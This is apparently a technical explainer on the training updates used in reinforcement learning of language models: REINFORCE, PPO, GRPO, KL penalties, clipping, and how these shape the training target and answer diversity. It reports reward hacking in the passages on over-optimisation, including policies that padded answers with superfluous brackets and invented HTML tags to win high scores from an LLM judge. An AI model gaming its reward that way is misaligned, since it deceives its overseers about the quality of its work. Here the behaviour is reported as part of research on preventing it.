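# KL penalties, value heads, normalisation and clipping in the reinforcement learning of language models

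## The training update and its parts

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses to prompts, and a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and usually also supervised training on example answers.

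The reward affects the weights through an update with several parts. A typical training program penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, subtracts a baseline from the reward, rescales the result, limits how far any token's probability may move, and averages over tokens of responses that differ in length. Engineers added most of these parts to make training stable or to reduce the computation it needs. Some also affect what the model learns, including how long its answers become and how much they vary.

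Two kinds of reward are in common use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each response is scored by a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as the more established method and RLVR as the newest kind of post-training, suited to domains where a machine can verify the result. The usual domain is mathematics, where the model puts its final answer in a box and the program compares it with the known solution. Most published measurements of the parts described here come from open models trained with RLVR on mathematics, so they should be applied to RLHF with caution.

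### Text as a sequence of choices

Reinforcement learning theory deals with an agent that meets a state, picks an action and moves to a new state. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of the field, set out how writing text fits this scheme. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token, with $\theta$ standing for its weights. Choosing a token simply appends it to the text, so all the randomness lies in the policy's own choices. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

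$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The model normally receives the reward $R(x,y)$ once, after the last token. For a 400-token response, it makes 400 choices and receives one number, which isn't enough to determine which choices made the answer right or wrong. Language-model training usually doesn't discount rewards for delay, so the final reward counts equally for early and late tokens.

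### The policy gradient and the baseline

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the gradient of $J$ has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ makes this possible, because it turns the gradient of a sum into an average over responses that the policy actually writes:

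$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

The policy gradient is the gradient of expected reward with respect to the model's weights. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates it from sampled responses. For each token, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the token more probable, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction.

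With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this estimator only raises probabilities, and wrong answers contribute nothing. It is correct on average but very noisy, because the result depends heavily on which few responses the policy happens to sample. To reduce the noise, implementations usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and weight each token by $R - b$. This difference is a simple form of the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. The update raises a token's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

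Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient, provided that $b$ does not depend on the token that it helps to judge. The term that it adds has an expected value of zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \big] &= b \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} \\
&= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
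\end{aligned}$$

The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline can be a constant or a prediction made from the prompt and the text so far. A good baseline reduces the noise in the update and a poor one may increase it, but neither changes the update's average direction.

### Four responses to one prompt

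Suppose the policy writes four responses to one mathematics problem. Two are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other two are wrong and receive 0. The baseline is the average of the four rewards, which is 0.5.

| Response | Answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 100 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | correct | 200 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | wrong | 300 | 0 | −0.5 |
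| D | wrong | 400 | 0 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE with this baseline raises the probabilities of the 300 tokens in A and B and lowers those of the 700 tokens in C and D, giving every token the same weight of 0.5. Because each response gets a single reward for all its tokens, the update reinforces even a faulty line of algebra in A and discourages even a sound one in D.

Strictly, the average of the four rewards breaks the condition on baselines because it includes the reward of the response being judged, but the effect is small. REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO), a variant of the algorithm, compares each response only with the others. The other rewards average 1/3 for A, so its advantage is 2/3. They average 2/3 for D, so its advantage is −2/3. Lambert shows that the two versions differ only by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ responses, which is 4/3 here. This factor acts like a change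 in the learning rate.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Generating long responses is expensive, and plain REINFORCE uses each batch for a single update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a method, PPO, that takes several updates from the same batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio,

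$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1. A value of 1.3 means that the token has become 30% more probable since the policy wrote the response.

Weighting each advantage by this ratio would be enough if the policy moved only a little. Over several updates it may move a long way, and the objective rewards ever larger ratios on tokens with a positive advantage. PPO therefore clips the ratio. Its full objective, which the optimiser maximises, is

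$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[ \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big) \;-\; c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 \;+\; c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t) \Big].$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the clipping limit, for which Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2. $V_\theta(s_t)$ is the output of the value head, which predicts the final reward from a partial response and so gives each token its own baseline. The squared term trains that prediction towards a target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ computed from the rewards. $S$ is the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$. It measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the last two terms, and many implementations omit the entropy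 bonus.

None of this was designed for language. Schulman and colleagues compared forms of the objective by training small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. The objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. They also tried penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the best version averaged 0.74. The penalty applied to divergence from the old policy, a copy only one batch old.

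The KL penalty in language-model training has a different anchor. It measures the distance from the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from before reinforcement learning began. In RLHF with PPO the program subtracts it from the reward at every token:

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t = T]\, R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The first term is the reward for the whole response, which is added only at the last token $T$. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for diverging from the reference model. This penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

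In *Lecture 4* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes one round of this procedure. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The reference model computes its probabilities for the same tokens, and the program uses these to calculate the KL penalty. The program then calculates the advantages from the rewards and value predictions. The optimiser makes one or more passes over the batch, recomputing the policy's probabilities at each step while the old probabilities and the rewards stay fixed. The policy, value network, reward model and reference model are all large networks. Lambert estimates that, at 7 billion parameters each, the four take up about 56 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, not counting the additional memory needed for training.

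### Group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a version of PPO without the value network. It gave two reasons for the change. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a predictor that is accurate at every token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Its objective is

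$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[ \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{1}{G\,T_i} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \Big\} \Bigg],$$

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The expectation runs over prompts and over groups that the old policy generates. The remaining terms are these:

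- $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and every token of the response receives the same value. Normalisation, the division by the group's standard deviation, brings the advantages of different prompts to a common scale.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of token $t$ in response $i$. Clipping it to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far on the strength of one batch.
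- $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. Averaging over it gives each response one loss value whatever its length, and the factor $1/G$ then averages over the group.
- $\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. GRPO places it in the loss, where the optimiser differentiates it, and leaves the reward untouched.

In the example, the four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of +1 and C and D have an advantage of −1.

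Runs that share this formula may still differ in which of its terms affect the update. For *DeepSeekMath*, the developers sampled 64 responses per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update after each round of generation. The current policy and the old policy are then the same, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports different settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO a year later: 16 responses per question, a $\beta$ of 0.001, and 16 successive updates on each large batch, which is enough for the ratios to move away from 1. For the first reinforcement learning stage of its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers set $\epsilon$ to 10. At that value, a token's probability can grow elevenfold before the upper limit takes effect, and the lower limit is negative, so no ratio can reach it. Many later RLVR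 runs drop the KL penalty, on the argument that a program that checks answers stays reliable when the policy drifts.

### Noise and target

An action-independent baseline only reduces noise, but other terms change the quantity that training maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows how for rewards of 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over prompts, while GRPO maximises something close to the average of $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$. The difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the slope of $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$ is proportional to the reciprocal of this, $1/\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$. Both functions rise with $p$, so both algorithms push towards correct answers, but they weight prompts differently.

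The KL penalty deliberately changes the target, since the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty is in general different from the one that maximises reward alone. A value head does not bias the gradient if the algorithm only subtracts its prediction from the return. Most PPO implementations also use the prediction in place of part of the future reward, and Shen and colleagues explain that its errors can then bias the gradient. Clipping does not change the gradient while the ratios are at 1, but it removes the contribution of some tokens once the ratios move away from 1. The factor $1/T_i$ makes a token's weight depend on the length of its response. Lambert notes that this factor comes from common implementation practice and is not part of the formal derivation.

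### The question of attribution

People often attribute a change in a model's behaviour after training to the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and for the required format, neither of which depends on length. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer and included more checking and reconsidering. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", meaning that the model learned to think for longer because that helped it solve problems.

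*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered another explanation for at least part of the growth in response length. GRPO's averaging rule penalises each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one, which can make wrong responses longer even if the reward does not favour length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traced longer outputs to the same cause. Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics questions to the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero and found that it already produced phrases of self-correction, though less often than the model did after reinforcement learning.

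Neither account is conclusive for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the GRPO objective with each response as a single unit, so the formula does not show how the program averaged over tokens, and Liu and colleagues base their argument on the form in *DeepSeekMath*. A training setting also contributed. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

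A change in behaviour is evidence about the reward only if the other terms of the update don't affect that behaviour. In the four-response example, A and B earn the same reward at different lengths, and so do C and D, but the reward can still affect length indirectly. It favours shorter answers here because the correct responses are the short ones, and it would favour longer answers on a harder problem that only long responses solve. GRPO's averaging rule also affects length, because it lowers the probability of each token of D less than that of each token of C, although both responses are equally wrong. If answers to this prompt grew longer in training, these four responses would give no reason to attribute the change to the reward.

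The reward also doesn't determine how varied a policy's outputs are. A policy that always writes A gets the same reward as one that writes A and B equally often. The reward explains why C and D become rare, but not why B would disappear too. If B does disappear, the cause must be random sampling or the other parts of the update.

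## The KL penalty: what it does to the training target

Among policies that earn the same reward, a KL penalty favours the one closest to the reference model. A short derivation gives the exact form of the policy that training with this penalty aims for.

### The optimum

Take a single prompt and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of a whole response $y$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

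$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers call this direction, which averages over the policy's own responses, the reverse KL. The policy that maximises $J_\beta$ is

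$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, the optimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. To prove it, substitute $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + R/\beta - \log Z$ into the divergence of any policy $\pi$ from $\pi^*$:

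$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] + \log Z = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} J_\beta(\pi).$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is largest when the divergence on the left is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of his course. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that the identity also applies to networks that cannot represent $\pi^*$. The training target for such a network is the policy with the smallest reverse KL from $\pi^*$ among those it can represent.

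### A prompt that the reference solves one time in ten

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, the target succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 9. A $\beta$ of 1 multiplies them by 2.7 and gives a target success rate of 23%. A $\beta$ of 0.23 multiplies them by about 77 and gives 90%.

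In the earlier example with four responses, suppose the reference model writes the correct response A 9% of the time, the correct response B 1% of the time, and a wrong response, C or D, the other 90% of the time.

| Distribution | A (correct) | B (correct) | C or D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Target at β = 1 | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| Target at β = 0.23 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
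| Limit as β approaches 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Changing $\beta$ changes the target, but subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward would leave every row as it is, because the factor $\exp(-b/\beta)$ is the same for all responses and cancels against $Z$.

Removing the penalty is different from making it very small. At $\beta = 0$, every mixture of A and B is optimal. For any positive $\beta$ there is a single optimum, which approaches the last row of the table as $\beta$ shrinks. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, meaning the reference model with its wrong answers removed. It is the policy closest to the reference among those that are always right.

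The same $\beta$ also gives different target success rates for different prompts. A target success rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

Published runs use much smaller values of $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 70 billion, so the target for this prompt contains roughly one wrong answer in 8 billion. The penalty is too small to prevent this. The filtered model's divergence from the reference is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3, which gives a penalty of 0.09 at this $\beta$, while moving from 10% to 100% correct raises the expected reward by 0.9. GRPO weakens the penalty further relative to the reward, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which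 is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, but doesn't divide the penalty. The exact formula then no longer holds, because the standard deviation changes as the policy improves.

A small penalty therefore does little to stop the model from learning to answer correctly. It mainly discourages changes that don't increase the reward, such as a new writing style or a shift from B to A.

### Drift and over-optimisation in RLHF

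The penalty came into language-model training with RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, for two purposes: to keep the text fluent and to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. They did not fix $\beta$. As Lambert describes their method, they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the coefficient after each step:

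$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the measured divergence from the reference. $\beta$ rises by 2% if $D_t$ is at least 20% above the target, and falls by 2% if $D_t$ is at least 20% below it. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, so they can be compared. InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI trained by RLHF in 2022, combined the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text, because performance on public language benchmarks had fallen. Later programs mostly returned to a small constant $\beta$, such as 0.05 in open-instruct, an open training program.

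When the policy drifts away from text that the reward model scores reliably, the score may keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The formula for the optimum shows how much the penalty protects against it. If the reward model overrates a response by $\delta$, the target multiplies the response's probability by an extra factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, this factor is 2.7 for an error of 0.05 and nearly 500 million for an error of 1. The penalty therefore protects only against errors that are not much larger than $\beta$.

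Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite that work for the observation that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Their own experiments were more favourable to the penalty, at least where the reward had exploitable errors. They trained small models from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family with three sources of reward: a reward model for answers to general instructions, and either a language model judge or a checking program for answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures below are win rates against reference answers for the instructions and true accuracies on test problems for GSM8K.

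| Source of reward | Model size | Before RL | RL without penalty | RL with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Checking program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Checking program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

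The penalty helped in every run with a learned reward or a judge. The most extreme case was the 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) model trained against a judge, which ended far below its starting accuracy without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies trained against judges fill their answers with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. With a checking program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. These are small models, and Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs for only three of the six settings: the 1.5B model with a reward model, and the 0.5B model with a judge and with a checking program. Gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the policy gradient and leaves the policy free to move away from the reference, beat the KL penalty in all six settings.

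### The dispute over verifiable rewards

The contrast in this table fits the usual argument for dropping the penalty in RLVR, which is that a checking program stays reliable when the policy drifts. Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO, omits the term, and so does DAPO, another training recipe from 2025. Dymetman attributes both omissions to a belief that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

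By 2026, omitting the KL penalty had become common practice for models that use tools. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference model. When he and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work at a command line, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to 0. Lambert thinks drift between the policy and the copy that generates its responses is a more pressing problem in such systems than drift from the initial model.

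A policy may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which many policies could solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find one with a small divergence from the original. They attribute this to training on the policy's own samples. The tendency isn't guaranteed to hold in a long run, but it gives less reason to assume that a policy trained without a penalty will lose what it learned earlier.

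*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reverse KL confines the policy to responses that are already likely under the reference, and so keeps it from finding new solutions. The formula for the optimum supports this only for a large $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.04$, a reward of 1 outweighs a reference probability of one in a billion. Language models also give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the penalty does not strictly exclude any solution. The practical obstacle is that a policy almost never samples a one-in-a-billion response, and removing the penalty doesn't make that first sample any more likely. The penalty may still slow the policy as it gradually moves towards such a solution.

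By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) found that GRPO depended heavily on the penalty when rewards were rare. Kaddour trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences made up of two symbols, and rewarded it only if the whole output was correct. GRPO sampled eight outputs per prompt. For sequences of length 7, its final error rate was 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. For length 8, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. At lengths 9 and 10, GRPO learned nothing useful without the penalty, but reached error rates of 30.0% and 50.4% with it.

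This result doesn't bear directly on the dispute, because Kaddour's network had no pretrained abilities to preserve and his penalty apparently measures divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. Such a penalty limits the size of each step, much as clipping does, but lets the policy move any distance from its starting point over many steps. The experiment is therefore evidence that GRPO can become unstable when it takes several updates on sparse rewards, but not that a model needs to be kept close to its pretrained version.

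A checking program does not remove every form of over-optimisation either. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder set of problems, with a checking program and no KL penalty. On the question categories where the model's initial accuracy was lowest, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Gradient regularisation prevented the decline on the hardest categories. Ackermann and colleagues did not report whether a KL penalty would also have prevented it.

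### Resetting the reference

ProRL, a recipe for long RLVR runs, keeps the penalty but replaces the reference model with the current policy from time to time. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these resets were originally meant to keep the penalty from dominating the reward once the policy had moved far from the reference.

From the viewpoint of the optimum, a reset merely weakens the penalty. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$. That policy becomes the new reference, and the second round multiplies it by $\exp(R/\beta)$ again. After $i$ rounds, the target is proportional to

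$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{i\,R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the target of a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller $\beta$ could therefore replace the resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model to supply the training preferences and to judge the final summaries. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched the score with resets. The win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% for GRPO with a tuned, fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets also raised the win rate of a larger Pythia model from 68.5% to 76.4% and that of a 0.5B Qwen model from 54.1% to 70.2%. They did not help a 1.5B Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

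Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum thus led to different policies, so the result depends on how the policy is trained as well as on the target. Ackermann and colleagues think that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in the weights hardly alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate. In their runs, the reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs did fall as the gradient shrank. However, resets require many more gradient steps, and they had no consistent advantage over a fixed penalty on the general instructions. All these comparisons used learned reward models, so they don't show whether resets were responsible for ProRL's results on checkable tasks.

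### Variety at the optimum

Many developers see the KL penalty as a protection against loss of variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has an optimum without variety, so that even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two responses at the optimum, in which $Z$ cancels:

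$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

When rewards differ, the last term grows quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. For two responses that are equally probable under the reference, the table gives the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's under the target.

| β | Example of use | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 1 |
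|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.04 | *DeepSeekMath* | 12 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | open-instruct | 7 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | none of these runs | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a small $\beta$ makes the target concentrate on whichever answer scores slightly higher. The same happens in RLVR if the developers add a graded bonus for format or brevity. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the target puts almost no probability on correct answers that miss a bonus of 0.1.

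A response with a lower reward can still be more probable under the training target if the reference favours it strongly enough. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other with a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. By the formula, the two are equally probable at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$. In the simulation, the preference did switch to the higher-reward region between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

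For equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the earlier table, A remains nine times as probable as B in every row. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. Their remedy is to raise the reward of the rarer good responses. They choose a good response $z$ that the reference favours, and for every other good response $y$ they replace the reward with

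$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

All good responses then have the same probability at the optimum. With a $\beta$ of 0.04, raising B's reward from 1 to about 1.09 is enough to make it as probable as A. GX-Chen and colleagues report that adjusting rewards this way improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

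How well the title's claim holds depends on the reward and on what counts as collapse. Under graded rewards and a small $\beta$, the target is narrow by any standard. Under a strict reward of 0 or 1, the target loses only wrong answers. It is as varied among correct answers as the reference was, though not evenly spread across them.

Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR raised the accuracy of single answers but lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, sometimes below its level before training. The exact optimum of the penalised objective cannot lower pass@k on the training prompts, because its success rate $p^*$ is at least $p_{\text{ref}}$ for every $\beta$, and pass@k, which equals $1-(1-p^*)^k$, rises with $p^*$. The decline must come from training that fails to reach the optimum, from the absence of a penalty or from poor transfer to new problems.

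*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will practically never be sampled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward. The penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

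### Reversing the direction of the penalty

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives a common explanation of the problem: reverse KL is "mode-seeking", so the policy settles on one kind of answer, while forward KL, which averages over the target's samples, makes the policy cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match a varied target under either direction. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a related result for mixtures of an old and a new behaviour in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Reverse KL towards a target that contains both behaviours recovers both, whereas forward KL on data that shows only the new one drives the old one's share to zero.

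With a forward KL penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the optimum is instead $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Like reverse KL, this penalty preserves the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded responses, but it leaves much more probability on responses with lower rewards. For the prompt with a 10% success rate and a $\beta$ of 0.04, the target contains 3.6% wrong answers, compared with one in 8 billion under reverse KL. The target still becomes narrow if $\beta$ is small enough. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds the probability outside the best strategy by $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$, where $\nu$ is the reference probability of that strategy and $\Delta$ is its lead in reward over the next best.

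Experiments have given conflicting results on which direction works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL gave better results on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, possibly because forward KL kept the policy more random than the task required. Dymetman cites work by Li and colleagues in which forward KL improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@k. The direction a program actually penalises also depends on how it estimates the divergence.

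### Falling short of the optimum

A real network may be unable to represent the target, or may not reach it. In that case, an objective with a small $\beta$ does little to preserve variety. For the earlier prompt with responses A and B, suppose one policy writes only A and is always right, while another keeps the nine-to-one mixture of A and B but makes a mistake 1% of the time. At a $\beta$ of 0.23, the mixed policy has the higher objective, 0.478 against 0.446. At 0.04, the policy that writes only A scores higher, 0.904 against 0.901, because one percentage point of accuracy outweighs the extra penalty for dropping B.

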